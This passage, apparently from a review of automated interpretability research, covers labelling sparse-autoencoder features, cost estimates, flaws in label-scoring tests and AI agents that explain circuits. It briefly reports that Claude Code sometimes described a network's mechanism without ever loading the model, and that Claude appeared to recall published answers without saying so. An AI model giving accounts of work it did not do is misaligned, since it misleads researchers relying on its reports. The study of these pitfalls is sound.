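Here h is the model's activation at one position, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the typical size of the activations, and α sets the strength. The later layers then turn the altered activations into a label. Meng and colleagues trained these layers on up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia and tested them on features not used in training.

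The best version, based on a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, agreed with the existing label for 52%, 81% and 56% of features on three test sets. Without the training, the same model agreed for 1% to 3%. The 81% comes from 200 features near the start of the autoencoder's list, which the autoencoder's training prioritizes, so the other two figures better represent the whole list. Those figures may still be too high, because the test sets contained only features whose existing labels had passed a quality filter. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers, falling as low as 4%.

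These percentages cannot show an improvement over the older method, because they treat its labels as the correct answers. If SAEVerbalizer gives a better label that differs from the old one, it is marked wrong. This may have happened in a few cases that Meng and colleagues picked out. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's label was "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active. The advantage measured so far is that each new label takes much less computation. Checking whether a label is right still requires testing it on text.

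### What 34 million labels cost

Andrylie and colleagues report what they paid. Labelling and scoring their 540 features cost about $50, of which the labels accounted for $5 and the scoring for $45. At that rate, the 34 million features of the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost:

$50 ÷ 540 features ≈ $0.093 per feature

$0.093 × 34,000,000 features ≈ $3.1 million

Of this, about $315,000 would go to writing the labels and $2.8 million to scoring them. Scoring costs more because the language model reads 40 excerpts at once to write a label, but then has to judge 200 more for the two tests. The total is about $11,000 for each of the 283 working years that a human reader would need.

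More recent prices vary widely. For 2024, EleutherAI gives the cost of each step with a cheap model and a strong one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give figures for 2026, including an estimate for GPT-5.4. The table applies these prices to 34 million features. Its 2024 scoring costs assume the same 200 judgements per feature, in batches of five.

| Work | Source of the price | Model | Per feature | 34 million features |
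|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | EleutherAI | GPT-4o mini | $0.00016 | $5,400 |
| Label only | EleutherAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0034 | $116,000 |
| Scoring only | EleutherAI | GPT-4o mini | $0.005 | $170,000 |
| Scoring only | EleutherAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.10 | $3.5 million |
| Label and scoring | Andrylie and colleagues | GPT-4.1 for the labels | $0.093 | $3.1 million |
| Label only | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $6,800 |
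| Repeated testing and revision | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $207,000 |
| Repeated testing and revision | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.124 | $4.2 million |

The estimate for GPT-5.4 may be too low, because the same method gives $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the cost Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured.

Writing a label for every feature is cheap by the standards of AI companies, even with a strong model. Checking every label thoroughly costs roughly 10 to 30 times as much. Researchers can save most of that money by checking a sample. At the rate Andrylie and colleagues paid, scoring 10,000 randomly chosen labels would cost about $830 and estimate the whole list's average accuracy to within about one percentage point. But it would not identify the bad labels among the millions outside the sample, so someone who looks up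 one of those features would not know whether its label is accurate.

### A list to search

Labeling features does not shorten the list of them. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million features for that model, so a label for each would make 16 million entries. The labels in EleutherAI's tests averaged about 30 tokens. At that length, labels for 34 million features would total about a billion tokens, which is too much for a person to read. Labels are useful first as an index, in which a person can look up "Texas" or "French" and read only the matching entries.

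Searching the labels works only if they mention what the person is looking for. A search for "French" would have missed the feature for informal French, because its original label mentioned only technology and troubleshooting.

InterpAgent can search the activations instead. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the system runs prompts in Spanish and other languages through the subject model and looks for features that are significantly more active on the Spanish ones. A language model then screens these candidates. In a test with language families, the screening left few enough candidates for a person to read easily: six of 3,394 for Arabic and Hebrew, and 30 of 753 for English, German and Dutch.

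Researchers usually cannot tell how much such a search has missed, because nobody has the complete answer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando could partly check their search on one of the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained. Gao's team had spent about a day manually identifying four neurons in the model's first layer that help it close quotation marks in computer code. The automated search found two of them in less than two minutes. One of the two it missed acts at a point in the network that the search did not measure. The other responds to both single and double quotation marks, and the search was designed to find neurons that distinguish between them.

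## What a label's score does and does not show

Few people who look up a label will read the texts behind it, so most will judge it by its score. Researchers also use average scores to choose between autoencoders and between labelling methods. Both uses assume that high-scoring labels are right.

### Tests that give away the answer

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checks whether fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, can be passed without reading the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The main scorers were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

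A typical test has 20 excerpts on which the feature is active and five on which it is not. Because the groups differ in size, Chen used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected)

Answering yes every time would be right for 80% of the excerpts but would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The language models averaged 0.838. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token has a mark, without using the label, reached 0.979.

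The rule works because of how the software prepares the excerpts. It cuts active excerpts to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. It then marks the most active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. Inactive excerpts have no activations, so the software marks randomly chosen positions instead. But it resets the random number generator to the same starting point each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every inactive excerpt, and almost never in the middle.

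The score of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the software's code, because Neuronpedia did not store the originals. Chen had to infer which version of the software had run, and a different starting point would have put the marks in the inactive excerpts elsewhere. With random positions, the rule scores 0.880. Inactive excerpts average 3.6 marks among 17 tokens, so a mark would land in the middle about a fifth of the time. The rule's average is still above that of the language models, but it beats them in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. A second rule uses only the number of marks, which is higher in inactive excerpts (3.6 against 1.9 on average), and scores 0.969.

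Other tests have different cues. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in inactive excerpts, and a rule based on that position reaches 0.978. The software also tests each label on 50 excerpts, 10 of which it already showed to the model that wrote the label. OpenAI's data for simulation lists the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly before the random ones. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout the first five texts and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not shown this order, so it could not have used it.

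The fuzzing scorers' input included the marks, but Chen found no sign that they relied on the middle one. In a separate set of 50 features, each of three scorers judged 16 excerpts in which the middle token pointed to the wrong answer. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active excerpts and rejected all five inactive ones. These cases are too few to settle the matter, and it is still unknown whether the scorers used the number of marks. Training a scorer on such data is riskier. When Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts, a version given no labels scored 83% as high as the version given them.

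Published rankings of features may therefore be sound even if the scores are too high. To test this, Chen scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. The average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on excerpts cut at random positions from ordinary web text, although the two sets of excerpts also differed in length and in the share of inactive text. The rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.732, and the test did not show that the cue had changed the order of the features. But in simulated data, the test began to detect a distortion only when the cue's weight in the scores reached 0.6, so it could have missed a smaller one.

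Chen proposes reporting two controls beside every score. The first is the best result any rule can get without reading the label. The second is the scorer's result when the labels are shuffled, so that each feature gets another feature's label. A score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats the first control and falls to that control's level or below when the labels are shuffled.

| Simulation test | Scorer | Correct labels | Shuffled labels | Best rule without labels |
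|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neurons | GPT-4 | 0.160 | not reported | 0.227 |
| OpenAI's neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |
| Excerpts cut at random | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Excerpts cut at random | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

The second row shows why both controls are needed. Jev's score falls sharply with the wrong labels, so Jev clearly uses the labels, but a rule based only on the order of the texts scores higher. Both scorers pass on the excerpts cut at random.

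For fuzzing, Chen also derived a limit on any rule that sees only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of marks differs between active and inactive excerpts. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the software gave each inactive excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen active one, TV would be 0, and a rule that used only the marks could do no better than guessing. Chen has not yet built such a test.

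### Wrong predictions and missing causes

Even a test without cues can overlook errors if it contains too few difficult cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words and phrases that fit the label, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on those words and phrases. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label.

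The 300 neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and only 50% of the examples that activated them fit the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among these neurons, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, which makes a correlation harder to find, but a reader still could not use the scores to pick out the best labels.

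The paper shows how this can happen with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score uses five texts with strong activations and five random ones. The strong activations all come from "2000", so the mistake can only show up if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is:

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

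In the other 99.5% of tests, a label that is wrong about one of its two years could get a perfect score. Writing new examples from the label would expose the mistake immediately, because half of them would mention 2001.

A label can also predict activations well without identifying what the model uses to produce its output. To test this, the researchers recorded a neuron's activation while the model processed "The year after 2000 is", then inserted that value while it processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. In tests like this for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, they changed groups of neurons whose labels matched the concept.

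In most of the tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels did better only for numbers. Choosing neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others worked much better, and in the first layer the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect. The network therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones to edit. The labels were for single neurons in an old model, so the result may not hold for autoencoder features. In either case, scores based only on inputs could not reveal whether labels have this problem.

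### Labels for an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores require a network that has learned anything. They compared each trained model in the open Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with versions whose weights were random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these models, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As a control, they gave a trained model random input in which the same word had a different representation every time it occurred.

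For the larger models, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a single-layer network. So the score is least informative for the larger models, where people need it most.

A possible reason is that text already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Any one passage contains only a few of the many words and topics in the language. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz + e, where z lists the few properties that are present, each column of D is the direction of one property, and e is noise. Multiplying by random weights W gives:

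Wx = (WD)z + We

A random network still contains the same few properties, only in different directions, so an autoencoder can find them again. If a label such as "the word *stop*" correctly describes a feature of that network, the label's high score is justified. But a random network cannot write a sensible sentence, so the feature cannot help explain how a model writes.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained networks when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each feature. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as features for abstract concepts would. They therefore do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They recommend comparing every score with the score for a random version of the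 same network.

### Features that miss matching texts

A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature is active on all harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this kind of assumption by measuring a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. They showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. They left out labels so that a bad result could not be due to a bad label. In early trials, adding an automated label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

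They sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 of those were suitable for the test. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Anyone who used one of those 82 features to monitor a model would miss at least half of the cases that look relevant.

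To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared texts with the original excerpts without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The sample is small, but it suggests that the failures were mainly due to the features.

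The 6% may well be too low for the autoencoder as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rarely active or needed more context than a short excerpt, which removed 79% of the features in autoencoders of this size. Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, averaging 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a feature for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a more specific feature for algebra is active instead. A larger autoencoder can therefore have features for more precise concepts while each feature misses more examples of its concept.

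### Where in the process labels fail

A low score may be due to the feature or to the model that wrote the label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for telling these causes apart. Three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features from one autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool showed 20 excerpts, labels from three language models and three scores for each label.

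The experts first compared pairs of similar features. In one pair, the first feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated the second feature. Each label was accurate, so the arbitrary split was visible only when an expert saw both features together. The experts then judged whether the labels matched the excerpts and, if not, what had gone wrong. Each expert spent about two hours and sorted between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier extended these judgements to the rest, with the following results:

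| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good label | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Label misses a pattern in the form of words | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Label misses a topic or context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Feature is active on texts with no visible pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |

By this estimate, better label writing would help with 5 to 9% of the features, while nearly half have no pattern for a label to describe.

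Scores alone are bad at identifying these noisy features. Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a rule that sorted features using only similarity and score thresholds. The experts recognised 67 to 87% of the noisy features, while the rule recognised only 10% and classified 58% as having good labels. A stricter threshold would accept fewer noisy features, but would probably also reject some good labels.

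Over all five categories, however, individual experts did barely better than the rule. On a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight, they scored 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the rule. The three experts combined scored 0.62, but that result contains no guesses by the classifier, because the comparison used only the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's guesses based on them scored 0.23 to 0.29. Human review therefore helped much more with the features people looked at than with the thousands they did not. One member of the research team, working with Claude Opus 4.8, decided the correct answers, so these are also a matter of interpretation.

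### Features without a short description

A better scorer would fix some of these problems. Test excerpts without cues would stop label-blind rules from getting high scores, and more near misses would expose labels like "the years 2000 and 2001". Both changes would also make it easier to find labels that overlook a visible pattern, and a language model could then rewrite those labels. Errors about a feature's causal role need interventions instead, and no scorer can give a noisy feature a clear meaning.

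Some features may have a pattern that people can recognise but that is hard to put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore did not use written labels. They showed five excerpts, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, the researchers were right 65% of the time, and 78% for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features by difficulty much as they did (a correlation of 0.85).

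If people can find the odd excerpt in this test but the label scores badly, the label is probably the problem. If they cannot find it, rewriting the label is unlikely to help. But the odd excerpt is unrelated text, not text that almost fits, so a feature can pass even if nobody knows exactly what its meaning includes. The test also produces nothing a person could search.

Other features, like the one that promotes words about reputation, may be easier to describe by their effects. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated directly from the weights which words each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Others may instead affect which earlier tokens the model uses. The share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, and the remaining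 three quarters may still be explainable, because a feature can have a clear meaning without promoting related words. Some of the features that looked noisy to Kim's experts, who saw only the texts that activate them, may also have a clear effect on the output.

Even a feature with a recognisable pattern may need a label longer than one short sentence. A label with one exception can be brief and accurate, such as "words that begin with *sta*, except *state*". But a feature with low sensitivity may have many unrelated exceptions, and an accurate label would have to list them. If the average feature had three exceptions, its label would need four statements, one for the pattern and one for each exception, and labels for 34 million features would contain 136 million statements.

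## From labelled parts to an account of a behaviour

A label describes one component, but most questions about a network concern a behaviour that involves many. To answer such a question, a researcher has to choose the components that matter, describe each one, group those that share a role, and state how information flows between the groups. The resulting account can be short enough for anyone to read, but a mistake at any step can make it wrong.

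### Summarizing a circuit by hand

Ameisen and colleagues, for example, asked a small language model to complete an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". In their summary of the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote features for "DAG" as a whole. Other features represent the fact that the acronym already has an N.

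The summary leaves out how the model picks out the relevant earlier tokens. At each step, a language model draws on some earlier tokens more than others, and this distribution is called its attention pattern. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it traces what information moves between tokens but doesn't explain why that information moves. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention.

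Lindsey and colleagues report that, when a graph works well, a trained person can find the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that understanding can take longer. Only about a quarter of their prompts gave satisfying insight, so if the failed attempts took just as long, each success would take four to eight hours before any testing.

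Each success also covers only one prompt. In one poem, the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku had written any of the line that would end in "rabbit". They had expected the model to choose its rhymes at the end of a line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is good evidence of planning in that poem, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the list of features may have lacked the planned word, so the evidence does not show that the model generally plans its rhymes.

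### An agent that runs the experiments

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) automated the description and grouping of components. They used six circuits that other researchers had already found and explained. Each circuit has between 8 and 64 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

The best known of these circuits completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published explanation, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. The version in this study has 18 heads in six groups, but these three roles make up most of the explanation. Across all six circuits, experts had sorted 143 components into 25 groups.

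The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could check which tokens a head attends to and which words the head makes more likely. It could also replace a head's output with that head's output on a different sentence and measure the effect on the subject model's answer. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments.

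For example, one head attended mainly to the person who was not giving anything. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head responds only to acts of giving and that it picks out names early in the sentence. To test these, the agent wrote new sentences with other verbs, with the names in reverse order and with three people. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, and made 6,382 calls in total. Claude then grouped the components using their descriptions and the evidence for them, without further experiments.

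GPT-5 scored the results by matching each description to one of the published ones. The agent was competitive with the experts, although it usually did not reproduce their explanations perfectly. A much simpler system did about as well. It ran a fixed set of experiments on ten prompts, gave Claude all the results at once and asked for a description.

Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent because it tested whether its hypotheses held for new sentences, which a comparison of final descriptions does not measure. This is reasonable if the published descriptions are too narrow to reveal the benefit. But the thousands of extra experiments did not consistently improve the accuracy that the study measured.

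### Published explanations as a yardstick

Claude may also have already known some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit without any experimental results, it listed the groups of heads, their positions in the network and their roles. Such recall would have been easy to miss during the analysis, because Claude never said it recognised the task, mostly used its own terms and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit.

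A separate problem is that an AI interpreter can guess the explanation. Claude did not acknowledge knowing the published result for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but it could propose a similar algorithm from the task alone. Researchers have explained only a few such circuits in detail, and the same kinds of role recur in them, so a plausible guess has a good chance of being right.

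To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with randomly rearranged ones:

result shown to Claude = (1 − α) × real result + α × rearranged result

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. At lower values accuracy hardly fell, perhaps because Claude recovered the pattern despite the noise or because its memory filled the gaps. This experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

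Some of the published explanations are doubtful. Researchers had described one head in Pythia 160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label describes a real tendency, but it does not hold in most cases. An interpreter that reported this accurately could get a lower score for disagreeing with the experts.

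The researchers therefore propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the subject model's output. They exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend, and separately those that determine what information the heads pass on:

distance = ½ × (√JSD of the first exchange + √JSD of the second exchange)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much an exchange changes the next-token probabilities. A silhouette score then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more coherent groups.

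| Circuit | Heads | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent (average) | Single pass (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 18 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia 160M | 14 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | 8 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | 27 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | 64 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

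On each of the four smaller circuits, the best run of at least one system equalled or beat the experts' groups. On the circuit with 64 heads, the best run scored −0.08, compared with 0.17 for the experts. This would fit with grouping getting harder as explanations get longer, but a single large circuit, from a different model, is weak evidence. The test also doesn't score the descriptions, so a coherent group with a completely wrong description would still score well.

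### Circuits with built-in answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided published answers by using 84 small networks with known circuits. They left out the Mary and John task because interpreters might remember it. Each network began as a short program, which software converted into the weights of a network similar to a language model. Further training made the weights more realistic while keeping each step of the program in a known component, so the researchers could write a correct description of every component by consulting the program.

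One network computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "c, x, a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A layer of neurons first marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position.

The researchers' agent, HYVE, explains one component at a time. It observes the component's activations on different inputs, proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code for an intervention to test it. In the example, the neuron layer's output for "x" differed greatly from its output for other tokens, so HYVE proposed that the layer detects "x". Replacing the activations for an "x" with those of another token changed the result almost exactly as if the "x" had not been there.

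If an experiment refutes a hypothesis, HYVE tries again, up to three hypotheses in all. Once it has covered every component, it assigns each to one of five general roles, describes it in a sentence and writes a summary of the whole task. Khan and colleagues tested HYVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role for a component | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
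| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct summary of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A component description earned 1 point if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions and summaries, and the lower score counted. On a sample, these scores agreed well with those of human raters.

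The role scores look better than they are. Each of the five roles belongs either to attention heads or to neuron layers, and some roles are more common than others. A rule that gave each component the most common role for its type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without any experiments. Qwen barely beats that score, and Claude beats it by 15 percentage points.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about long explanations. Its circuits have 1.94 components on average and 10 at most, so a person could read every description in full. Larger tests would be affordable. HYVE with Claude cost about $148 for all 84 circuits, or $0.91 per component, and at that rate a graph with 400 nodes would cost about $360.

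### Correct summaries with wrong parts

Gemini summarized 83% of the tasks correctly, although its component descriptions scored only 0.59. A partly correct description earns half a point, so between 18% and 59% of the descriptions were fully correct. Many correct summaries must therefore have been based on at least one faulty description.

This is possible because the interpreter also receives examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Under HYVE's instructions, the examples take priority if they conflict with the mechanisms it has found. A model given the input "c, x, a" and the outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3 can often work out the task without any information about the network's components.

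Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the same language model and information as HYVE but no prescribed procedure. It summarized 76.7% of them correctly, the same share as HYVE, but its component descriptions were worse. In 12 cases it observed the subject model without intervening on it. In four it never loaded the subject model, so its account of the mechanism was based only on the examples.

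Analysing the components still helps. When HYVE ran without its interventions, the share of correct summaries fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude. A correct summary is therefore weak evidence that the component descriptions are right.

The network that counts "x" shows how a wrong part can go unnoticed. One description correctly said that the attention head computes the running fraction, but added that it attends more strongly to "x" than to other tokens. In fact it attends to all of them equally. Suppose it gave "x" twice the weight of the others. For "c, x, a", the final result would then be:

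(1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 1/2

The correct result is 1/3. Someone who used the description to predict the network's output would get the wrong answer, even though the summary of the task was right.

HYVE's own test could miss such a mistake. One of its plans replaced the head's output with its average and checked whether the fraction came out wrong. That shows that the network needs the head, but not how the head weights the tokens. Human raters scored GPT-5.4's validation plans highest, at 1.71 out of 2 compared with 1.24 for Claude, but nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run. If HYVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. Readers of a summary that leaves out "tentative" would not know that no experiment had supported the claim.

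The researchers also tried HYVE on an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B, using ten components involved in adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best summaries on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's activity was related to the answer. The test covered only one circuit, and the correct roles came from the researchers' own experiments, but the result is a reason not to choose an interpreter by the quality of its summaries.

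### How errors accumulate

Even good descriptions become unreliable in large numbers. If each is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that all n are correct is pⁿ. At 79%, the best score for roles on the benchmark, ten components would all be correct about 9% of the time:

0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

| Components | 79% correct | 95% correct | 99% correct | 99.9% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
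| 2 (average benchmark circuit) | 62% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 (largest benchmark circuit) | 9% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 64 (objects in boxes) | under 0.0001% | 4% | 53% | 94% |
| 400 (a pruned attribution graph) | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2% | 67% |

For an explanation with n statements to have an even chance of being entirely correct, the error rate per statement has to be about 0.69/n. For a million statements, that is one error per 1.4 million statements. No labelling method described so far comes close to this rate.

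The calculation is too pessimistic when several components do the same job. Suppose nine heads form three groups of three, and an interpreter describes each group by the role that at least two of its heads seem to have. At 79% accuracy per head, the chance of getting one group right is:

0.79³ + 3 × 0.79² × 0.21 ≈ 0.89

The descriptions of all three groups would then be right at once about 70% of the time, compared with 12% for all nine individual descriptions. But this works only if the heads are grouped correctly and the interpreter does not make the same mistake about several heads in a group. A language model that misreads one name-copying head may well misread the others in the same way.

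Shared mistakes can also make the formula give too low an estimate of how many circuits are explained entirely correctly. If some circuits are harder than others, errors concentrate in the hard ones, leaving more of the rest free of errors. In the extreme case, an interpreter with 79% accuracy gets everything right in 79% of circuits and everything wrong in the others. A reader is then more likely to get a flawless explanation, but can't rely on the correct parts of a bad one to reveal its errors.

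A mistake in a description leads to a wrong answer only if it affects the part of the explanation that the question depends on. For example, someone who only wants to know whether the "x" network uses earlier tokens can safely rely on the description with the wrong weights.

The formula is too optimistic in other respects. The 79% is the accuracy for choosing one of five roles, and fully correct descriptions are rarer. Ten components can also have up to 45 connections between them, and a summary of how information flows can be wrong about any of these connections or omit a component.

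Redundancy in the subject model can cause errors in interpretation. In the addition circuit, one attention head carries the third number to where the model produces the answer, but only as a backup. HYVE with Claude first proposed that this head was a main route, then found that removing it made no difference. When it removed the head along with two others that carry the same number, accuracy fell significantly further. An interpreter that tested components only one at a time would have dismissed the head as irrelevant.

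### Running a network on its labels

All these tests concern a few components or one behaviour. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested thousands of labels at once by running a network on activations that a language model predicted from the labels. This extends ablation scoring from single neurons to a whole layer.

Researchers rewrote one neuron layer of Pythia 160M. They trained a substitute for it with 32,768 features, of which only 32 are active on any token. An automated pipeline then wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. For every feature and every test text, Llama 3 8B used the label and the text to predict how active the feature was on the last token. The rewritten layer kept the 32 highest predictions and combined those features' directions to produce its output. The labels therefore replaced only the step that decides which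 features are active and how strongly, and each feature's effect was still a list of numbers.

Paulo and Belrose measured the result by the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the test texts, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss is better. To make the losses easier to interpret, they compared them with those of the same model at earlier stages of its training:

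| Version of the layer | Performance of the whole model |
|---|---|
| Original | Fully trained model (loss 3.19) |
| Substitute with real feature activations | Like a model trained on about 25% of the data |
| Substitute with activations predicted from labels | Like a model trained on 10–15% of the data |
| Output set to zero | Similar to using the predicted activations |

So using the 32,768 labels was only slightly better than deleting the parts they described. The substitute itself caused some of the damage, before any labels were used. A version based on a sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

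These figures also depend on a correction to Llama's raw predictions, which were far too high and made the model perform as if it had hardly been trained. Paulo and Belrose adjusted each feature's predictions to match the overall distribution of its real activations, which set most of the predictions to zero. When they based this adjustment on the real activations from the test texts, using the labels worked better than deleting the layer's output. They expect that a larger sample of predictions would achieve the same without using the test data, but the experiment had already required 327 million predictions.

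The main problem was false alarms. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the interpreter correctly predicts to be inactive. With N features, of which k are active, and specificity s:

false alarms = (N − k) × (1 − s)

A specificity of 99% would produce about 327 false alarms on every token, ten times the number of active features. The measured specificity was only about 80%, which gives more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Specificity would have to exceed 99.9% for there to be fewer false alarms than active features. The correction removed many false alarms, but also many correct predictions.

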